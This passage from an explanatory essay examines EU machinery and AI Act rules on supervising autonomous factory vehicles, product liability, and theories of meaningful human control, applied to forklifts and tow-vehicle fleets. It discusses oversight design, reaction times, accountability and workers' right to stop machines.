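The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about 18 months without the new AI requirements, unless the Commission makes them apply sooner. The gap could last longer if Parliament or the Council blocks the Commission's text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the AI Act. The consolidated Machinery Regulation dated 29 May 2026 predates these changes, so it omits the Commission's new task.

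The loss of Article 26 also weakens Article 14. A provider may build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained person watch a screen. Article 26 of the AI Act obliges the deployer to carry out such a measure. The Machinery Regulation covers manufacturers, importers and distributors, so only workplace safety law would oblige an employer to follow a similar instruction.

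From December 2027, the AI Act will require a factory that uses both an autonomous forklift and software that scores its workers to tell them about the software but not the forklift, even though the forklift could run them over. If the same type and model of software was lawfully put on the market before the deadline, employers can keep buying and using it without the new duties until its design changes significantly.

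### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for machines that learn. Before selling one, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable dangers that could arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way. The machine must not act outside its defined task and area of movement. Neither the machine nor its operators may change a setting or rule if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

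The machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its safety software, and these records must be kept for a year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years. Both exist "exclusively" to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation does not give the employer or an injured worker a right to see them.

Some of the rules on ergonomics seem to address concerns that Bainbridge raised. The European Union tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration and a work rate set by the machine. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. However, these principles aim to reduce fatigue and stress to "the minimum possible", and manufacturers and inspectors may disagree about what is possible.

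### What the supervisor sees and commands

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. Such machinery must move within an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

"Where relevant", such a machine must also have a supervisory function, a device through which a person receives information remotely and gives limited orders. The European Union specifies what the supervisor must see:

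- a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area
- an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation exists or is about to arise and requires the supervisor to intervene.

The supervisor can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisory function must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the function is off, the machine must not be able to operate.

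This condition on the start order addresses the danger at Goseong, where a man restarted a robot without knowing that his colleague was still underneath. But read literally, the condition also covers the stop order, so a supervisor whose camera picture has frozen could not stop the truck remotely, which the drafters can hardly have wanted. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop automatically when the picture is lost.

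The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when it is following a supervisor's order, so the supervisor cannot make a forklift drive into someone its sensors have detected. The rule does not help if the sensors have missed the person, as the Waymo car may have missed the school bus's signals.

The definition of the supervisory function also describes the surveillance as "non permanent". The device must be on whenever the machine runs, but the supervisor need not be looking at it. This is realistic, because people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail, and it means nobody should treat the supervisor as the main protection against a collision.

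### An autonomous forklift in a factory

Suppose a factory buys 15 autonomous forklifts that share the floor with people on foot. A learning camera system detects the people, and one employee supervises the fleet from an office. The main duties fall to three parties:

- The manufacturer must assess the risks, build in the protections and the supervisory function, and write instructions. Because the camera system keeps learning and performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. If a truck later proves not to comply, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it.
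- The integrator has no separate role in the regulation. However, if it connects the forklifts to doors and conveyors so that they work as one controlled system, that system counts as a machine and the integrator normally becomes its manufacturer. It must then assess the risks of the machines' interactions. A company that substantially modifies a forklift also takes on a manufacturer's duties for what it has changed.
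- The employer must assess the risks in its own factory, provide suitable equipment, maintain it and train its workers. These duties come from older EU directives on safety at work, which also require employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology.

The employer's older duties fill part of the gap left by Article 26, and the duty to consult workers is stronger than a duty to inform them. But no EU rule expressly requires the employer to give the supervisor authority to stop the fleet, to keep anyone at the screen, or to limit the number of trucks per supervisor. Member states may add such rules, because EU law lets them protect workers who use machinery as long as the rules do not allow anyone to modify a machine in a way that conflicts with the regulation.

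The rules also do not require anyone to show that the supervisor can react in time. Suppose a forklift travels at 2 metres a second and the alert sounds when a worker is 5 metres ahead. The forklift reaches the worker in 2.5 seconds. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took 2.72 seconds on average to respond, without having 14 other vehicles to supervise. The supervisor would usually act too late, even if the forklift met every requirement for information and commands.

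The reporting rules also leave a gap for near misses. The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, such as deaths and serious injuries, and the Commission only has to reflect this duty in the new requirements. The manufacturer will have to monitor its forklifts after sale, but without Article 26 the employer has no matching duty under the AI Act to report risks to the manufacturer. A forklift whose camera system often detects people late might therefore go uncorrected until it injures someone, even if workers have learned to jump out of its way.

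### Who pays after an accident

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive treats software as a product. When a court decides whether a machine was defective, it must consider the machine's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

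If a machine does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court presumes that the machine was defective. The Machinery Regulation can therefore help an injured worker's claim, even though it does not itself provide compensation. For example, a forklift that gave its supervisor incomplete information could be presumed defective, although the manufacturer could try to rebut this.

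A supervisor's mistake does not reduce the compensation a manufacturer owes to another injured person. If a defective forklift hits a worker while the supervisor is looking at a phone, the manufacturer still owes the worker full compensation, though it may try to recover a share from others. In this respect the directive works against the moral crumple zone. But if the forklift injures the inattentive supervisor, the court can reduce the compensation because the supervisor was partly at fault.

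An injured person generally has three years to sue, while the record of the machine's safety decisions only has to be kept for one. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the record by then. A worker's lawyer would be wise to ask for the record immediately.

If the forklift was not defective but the employer gave one supervisor too many trucks, the directive does not help the injured worker, and compensation depends on national law. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays, and the worker can normally sue the employer only if the employer caused the injury intentionally. The insurer can recover its costs from the employer if the employer was grossly negligent. An employer whose staffing was careless but not grossly negligent may pay little for an accident, so most of the incentive to provide enough supervisors has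 to come from inspections and insurance premiums.

### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People often cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Human oversight still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise justify. When the algorithm fails, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to correct it.

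Green wrote about government decisions, where an algorithm might advise a judge on whether to release a defendant. His argument also applies quite well to the forklift. A regulator who hears that a trained supervisor watches every truck and can stop it remotely may worry less about the camera system, even though the truck would reach someone before the supervisor could react. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that poor oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

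The best reply is that human oversight should be only one layer of protection, and that dropping the requirement would not make the machine safer. Gaube and colleagues present oversight as part of a larger system of risk management. They also distinguish between taking over when a system reaches its limits and detecting its errors. A forklift supervisor might be good at taking over, for example by checking the area before restarting a stuck truck, even if nobody could detect an error fast enough to prevent a collision.

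The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow a hierarchy of controls. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and an autonomous forklift must perform its safety functions without help. A manufacturer that follows these rules cannot rely on a human supervisor to make up for a bad sensor. Article 14 of the AI Act gives weaker support for this conclusion on its own.

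The reply does not fully answer Green, because it assumes that the supervisor contributes something. Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in advance and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The Commission could ask something similar of machinery manufacturers when it writes the new requirements. In a test, ordinary supervisors would watch the intended number of forklifts for a full shift while testers introduced faults without warning. If the supervisors missed most of the faults or noticed them too late, the manufacturer would have to show that the forklift is safe without supervision.

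## Designing for meaningful human control

European law lists what a machine's supervisor must be able to see and command, but a supervisor can have all of it and still be unable to prevent harm. The idea of meaningful human control, an attempt to define what is missing, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted more human control than a soldier pressing a button when a light comes on. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, an operator "in the kill chain" typically knows too little, has too little time and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes.

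The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. On this account, the process behind a person's decision must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may not meet the first requirement, because they may see a good reason to go outside and help a neighbour but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person does not meet the second, because they act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply similar conditions to people and machine together.

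### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a factory's managers want its autonomous tow vehicles, which pull carts of parts, never to hit anyone. The vehicles track this reason if they would stop whenever a person was in the way and would carry on if nobody was. It is not enough that a vehicle has never hit anyone, because it may only have been lucky.

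Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it seemed to work perfectly. A camera system trained on workers in yellow vests might similarly learn to detect vests instead of people. It would pass every test with the factory's own staff but miss a visitor in a dark coat.

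A stop button lets someone correct a vehicle after noticing a problem, whereas tracking concerns what the vehicle does when nobody presses the button. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a shift from causal control to looser coordination, in which the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons even if no one is operating it.

Engineers can also improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot safely interact with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. This fits the hierarchy of controls, since the lane removes the encounter.

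The theory leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. They can be a designer's, a lawmaker's or a manager's, and they can be bad. Software that ranks warehouse workers by speed may track its managers' reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. It is therefore more useful for a worker to ask whether the machine also responds to the worker's own reasons.

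### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

This person need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and to machines. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and the designers must make such a check possible. In a factory, whoever approved the vehicles' routes months earlier may similarly be responsible for a collision. A stop button lets somebody intervene in the moment, but it does not show that anyone understood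 the machine when they put it into service.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that a scanner near the floor cannot detect a forklift's raised forks, but assume the factory will keep forklifts away. The factory's safety manager accepts responsibility for the vehicles but believes the scanner detects everything. Tracing fails because no one person both knows the scanner's limits and accepts responsibility for the vehicles. The engineers and the manager could fix this by talking about the forks.

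Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses the Tempe crash to argue that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming the safety driver, or a software engineer, as the person responsible. The company must train that person, physically and mentally, and design the system so that they can feasibly act on that responsibility. Uber's operator had training and working pedals, so the remaining doubt is whether people could do the job attentively for months.

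### Four properties, applied to a factory

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make the theory usable by engineers. They propose four properties that a system should have, which they consider necessary but not jointly sufficient. For example, suppose a factory that makes washing machines buys six autonomous tow vehicles. Each pulls four carts from the store to the assembly line, forming a train 12 metres long.

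The system should have a moral operational design domain, which covers where the machine ought to operate as well as where it can. The tow vehicles can drive past the canteen at the end of a shift, because they stop for each person, but they should not, because 200 tired people would have to weave between them. They also should not wait in front of a fire door, even though they can. An engineer could draw the zones from a floor plan, but should consult the people who work there, because they know about routes that are not on the plan, such as the short cut everyone takes behind the paint store.

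People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a dangerous mismatch, where a driver believes the car has control while the car operates as if the driver does. On the factory floor, a signal light should distinguish a vehicle that may start moving by itself from one that will stay still until somebody restarts it. The operators at the Australian mine missed this distinction. The vehicle's software also has to allow for people who step between the carts to unload them.

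The property that concerns power can be written as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. If a supervisor in an office cannot see the loading bay, the factory should install a camera there or remove the supervisor's authority to restart vehicles in it. It should not rely on the supervisor to telephone first.

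Skills also fade without practice, so the factory could follow Bainbridge's advice and have someone on each shift drive a train by hand for one round. Staff could also practise recovering a vehicle with an unannounced fault. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles, reports that experienced operators are better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at handling several alarms at once.

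Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and human decisions. Someone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know it at the time, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions that led to any outcome. For the tow vehicles, the allocation of decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Draw or change a zone | Safety engineer together with workers from that area | Old and new boundary, the reason, who agreed |
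| Stop a vehicle | Anyone on the floor, including visitors | Time and place, and a reason if the person gives one |
| Restart a vehicle | A trained person standing beside the train | Who restarted it and how long the check took |
| Change speed or software | Engineering manager, after new braking tests | Version, test results, who was told |
| Close a route | The near-miss group, or the shift leader overnight | The reason and the condition for reopening |

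Anyone may stop the train, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, but restarting it is restricted because a mistake can crush someone. Anyone who steps between the carts should also take a key from the train so that it cannot move until the key is returned. Personal locks serve the same purpose in robot cells.

The near-miss group would meet weekly and include an assembly worker, a maintenance technician and the safety engineer. It needs the power to close a route. Otherwise, like the Amazon analysts who identified a risk, it will only be able to recommend a remedy.

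### A design that passes on paper

Suppose the factory leaves out the key and relies on a procedure. After a vehicle stops for an obstacle, any trained assembly worker may restart it, but must first walk round the train and press "path clear" on its screen. The log records the worker's name. An auditor checking for the four properties would probably approve, because the factory has drawn its zones carefully, the signal lights are clear, the workers have training and authority, and every restart can be traced to a person.

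A storage rack sticks out at one corner of the factory floor, and each of the six vehicles stops for it five times an hour, making 30 stops in total. Walking round a 12-metre train and looking between the carts takes about 40 seconds, so the checks take 20 minutes of every hour. The factory has not assigned anyone to do them, and the assembly workers have their own targets. They soon learn to press the restart button from the front of the train, which takes five seconds and is nearly always safe. But a worker standing there could miss a colleague kneeling between the last two carts to pick up a dropped part, and the train could injure that person when it moves.

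The log now shows that a named worker confirmed the path was clear when it was not. The worker had the authority to restart the vehicle and could do one check properly, but not 30 an hour on top of another job. The log identifies the worker who pressed the button, but not who placed the rack or who decided that the checks needed no extra staff. If investigators look no further, the worker becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

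Reviewing the durations in the same log, and not only the names, could have prevented the accident. Nobody can walk round the train in five seconds, so a reviewer would have known within a day that the checks were not happening. Moving the rack might reduce the stops to three an hour, which would need two minutes of checking. Sensors between the carts would protect a kneeling worker even if the check was poor.

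### What the recent evidence covers

Almost none of the recent evidence comes from factories. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews applications of the concept in weapons, automated driving and health care. He leaves out manufacturing because work on the concept is less advanced there, and says that the concept in general does not yet give explicit enough guidance for practice.

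*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025), which draws on the oil industry, shipping and aviation, comes closest to practical guidance. It defines meaningful human control as people's ability to control a system so as to avoid accidents, within human limits. This definition is narrower than the philosophers' because it omits responsibility, but it is easier to design for. The paper's advice follows the hierarchy of controls. For each safety-critical task that remains, designers should find out what the operator must notice, decide and do, and how long it takes. A task analysis of the restart check would have revealed the missing 20 minutes before the vehicles arrived.

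Johnsen and Park observe that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to notice, understand and act correctly. Saghafian and colleagues cite a finding that drivers of automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. That is ten times the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, presumably because those studies timed the first movement and not full recovery. A tow vehicle at 1.5 metres a second covers 40 metres in 27 seconds. The review by Saghafian and colleagues uses a literature search from November 2022, so it is less recent than its date suggests.

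Investigators can use the concept to review accidents. Johnsen and Park recommend that they reconstruct what the people involved believed at each moment, then examine the barriers that should have protected them, and then look for flaws in design, organisation and regulation. "Human error" is the starting point of such a review rather than its conclusion. Reviews can easily go wrong, however. In their own summary of Texas City, Johnsen and Park attribute the explosion to a high workload and a large number of alarms, although too few alarms worked there. Removing alarms in response would have made the next startup more dangerous.

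*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence on what oversight is like as a job. For three months, the researchers followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but the work was repetitive and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

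After about two months, the researchers changed the tutors' software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a missing connection between an overseer's intervention and its effect.

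The study involved answers about statistics, where a mistake could not injure anyone, and it did not test whether happier tutors caught more errors. But a near-miss group does similar work when it reads records of what a machine did and recommends changes. If the factory never tells a worker what happened to a report about the rack, the worker is unlikely to file another.

### Can anyone measure tracking?

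George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, note that earlier evaluations relied on crash analyses or on interviews that were not designed for the purpose. They put 24 drivers, all students or researchers aged 23 to 36, in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car drove at 50 kilometres an hour and overtook slower traffic. On every automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the collision.

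In one mode, the driver and the automation steered at the same time, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In the other, the automation gave way completely when the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel, and began to resume steering once the driver had relaxed for over a second. After each run, the drivers answered rating questions, such as whether the car had understood their intentions. The more the driver's and the automation's forces opposed each other, the less understood the drivers felt. They liked gentle guidance that matched what they wanted to do, but disliked resistance from the wheel.

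George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general. The link between feeling and force is useful because a car can measure force continuously, while drivers cannot keep filling in questionnaires. But a driver who has stopped paying attention doesn't resist the steering either, even while the car steers towards a motorcyclist. Low conflict can therefore mean that the automation is tracking the driver's reasons or that the driver has stopped paying attention. The number of times workers stop a tow vehicle is ambiguous in the same way.

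The factual side of tracking is easier to test. Engineers can put a dummy in the aisle, sometimes standing, sometimes kneeling and sometimes in a dark coat, and count how often the vehicle fails to stop. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a miss. They should also run the vehicle through an empty aisle, because people learn to restart a vehicle without looking if it keeps stopping for nothing.

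It is harder to test whether a machine responds correctly to reasons. Kozlovski argues that reasons do not always favour a single action, even after someone has weighed them all. Suppose the tow vehicles can either drive at walking speed past many people or take a route past few people that crosses the forklifts' path. A careful engineer might find neither option better, which would leave a tester with no right answer to compare the vehicle's choice with.

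*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) favours tracking over fixed ethical rules because it lets a vehicle adapt to the reasons people have in a particular situation. On a factory floor this flexibility has a drawback, since workers stay safe partly by knowing what the vehicle will do. People would do better to choose one of the two routes in advance, record why, and have the vehicle keep to it. The objection then carries little weight for this kind of decision, although it remains serious for a machine that has to weigh reasons by itself in traffic.

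### When the trail ends at a distant designer

Read literally, tracing requires only one person anywhere in the system's history. That person could be an engineer at the supplier's office in another country who fully understood the scanner and accepted responsibility for it, but who does not know that the factory has moved a rack and cannot stop a vehicle. If a vehicle killed a worker, the family could identify someone responsible, but nobody who could have prevented the death on the day.

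Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing should ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just help to find someone to blame. But their formal condition does not guarantee this. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility helps, because under it the engineer, who has no authority over the factory floor, should not carry the responsibility for what happens there.

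Calvert describes a model that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. Such scores could show that only the supplier understands the system. The model cannot determine what score is high enough, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that they do not know how much of each property is sufficient either. A factory could apply a simpler test. On every shift, including nights, the vehicles should run only if the factory can name someone on site who knows their current limits and can take them out of service without asking anyone.

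### How much control a person should keep

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, argue that AI must always remain under responsible human oversight. Their case is mainly about systems that develop their own objectives, which they place at the highest of three levels of autonomy. A tow vehicle that carries out deliveries and adapts to obstacles is at a lower level, and they do not object to that kind of autonomy. Their position therefore supports human control over the vehicle's purpose, but is little help in deciding whether a person or the vehicle should control the brakes.

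Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, grade control by risk, letting machines decide routine matters but requiring people to make the final decision in high-risk operations. But on a factory floor, as on a power grid, some of the most important actions cannot wait for approval. When a worker steps in front of a tow vehicle, waiting for a person to decide would probably kill the worker. Approval also becomes less effective when people must give it often. Faas and colleagues, following other researchers, say that someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight, as happened with the "path clear" button.

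The opposite position, that safety should never depend on a person, is much better advice for designers. It would have led them to put sensors between the carts. But they cannot follow it literally, because people still have to set up and maintain the protection and deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. For example, if a battery on one of the carts starts to smoke, the vehicle's sensors may still show a clear path, and it will pull the burning cart through the building until somebody stops it.

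A more defensible rule is that nobody's life should depend on another person paying attention at a particular second. People can be responsible for work that allows time to think, such as setting limits and investigating why a machine stopped, if they are given enough time to do it. They should also be able to stop the machine whenever they notice something it has failed to detect, in addition to its automatic safeguards.

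### A say in the design and a right to stop

Neither of these positions gives much of a role to the people who work beside the machine, who need one partly because of what they know. Only the assembly workers could have told the engineer about the short cut behind the paint store, or that the check took 40 seconds. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend interviews and workshops to define where a system ought to operate. Johnsen and Park cite a ship's bridge whose designers interviewed and observed its users, tracked their eye movements and tried out prototypes in simulators. The bridge satisfied its users and won safety and design awards, though awards do not show that fewer ships had accidents.

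When workers are consulted matters more than how many meetings are held. They should be involved while the factory can still choose a separate lane or a smaller fleet. Once it has bought the vehicles and promised its customers faster delivery, workers can influence little beyond details such as the colour of the floor markings.

Workers will not always ask for the safer option. People waiting for parts may want faster vehicles, especially if they earn a bonus for output, and someone who works next to a protruding rack may ask for a less sensitive scanner. So although workers should have a strong say over routes, times and tasks, they should not be able to weaken a protective stop. Where the safety engineer finds two routes equally safe, the workers should choose, since they will have to work around the vehicles.

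The right to stop work already has some legal protection. The European Union's framework directive of 1989 protects workers who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar but narrower rule. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Their employer sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The Court held that employers may not punish such a refusal, but noted that the rule does not require them to pay workers for work they refuse to do.

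These rules are of limited use against dangers that build gradually. A tow vehicle that brakes slightly later each week is not an imminent danger, and neither is a pace of work that will injure someone's shoulder within months. A factory's own rule should therefore go further and let anyone stop a vehicle they suspect is unsafe. One model is aviation's "just culture", which Johnsen and Park recommend. European aviation law defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The definition was written mainly to encourage reporting, so a factory would have to say explicitly that the protection also covers stopping a machine.

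Employers may fear that people will stop the vehicles too often, or use the right to do so in pay disputes. Suppose a stop costs €100 in lost production and a serious injury costs the worker, the employer and the insurer €1 million in total. A stop is then worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing such an injury, so allowing stops can be worthwhile even if most prove unnecessary. This calculation ignores the risk of each restart, which is another reason to investigate the places where stops are frequent rather than the people who make them.

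Contractors' employees most need protection from being punished for stopping a machine, and they are the least likely to have it. The man killed by the robot at Goseong worked for a contractor, as did everyone killed at Texas City. A site owner that never disciplines its own staff for stopping a machine can still decline, without giving a reason, to renew the contract of a cleaning or maintenance firm whose workers stop one. The owner should therefore write the right to stop machines into the contract and fit every vehicle with a stop button that works without a login.
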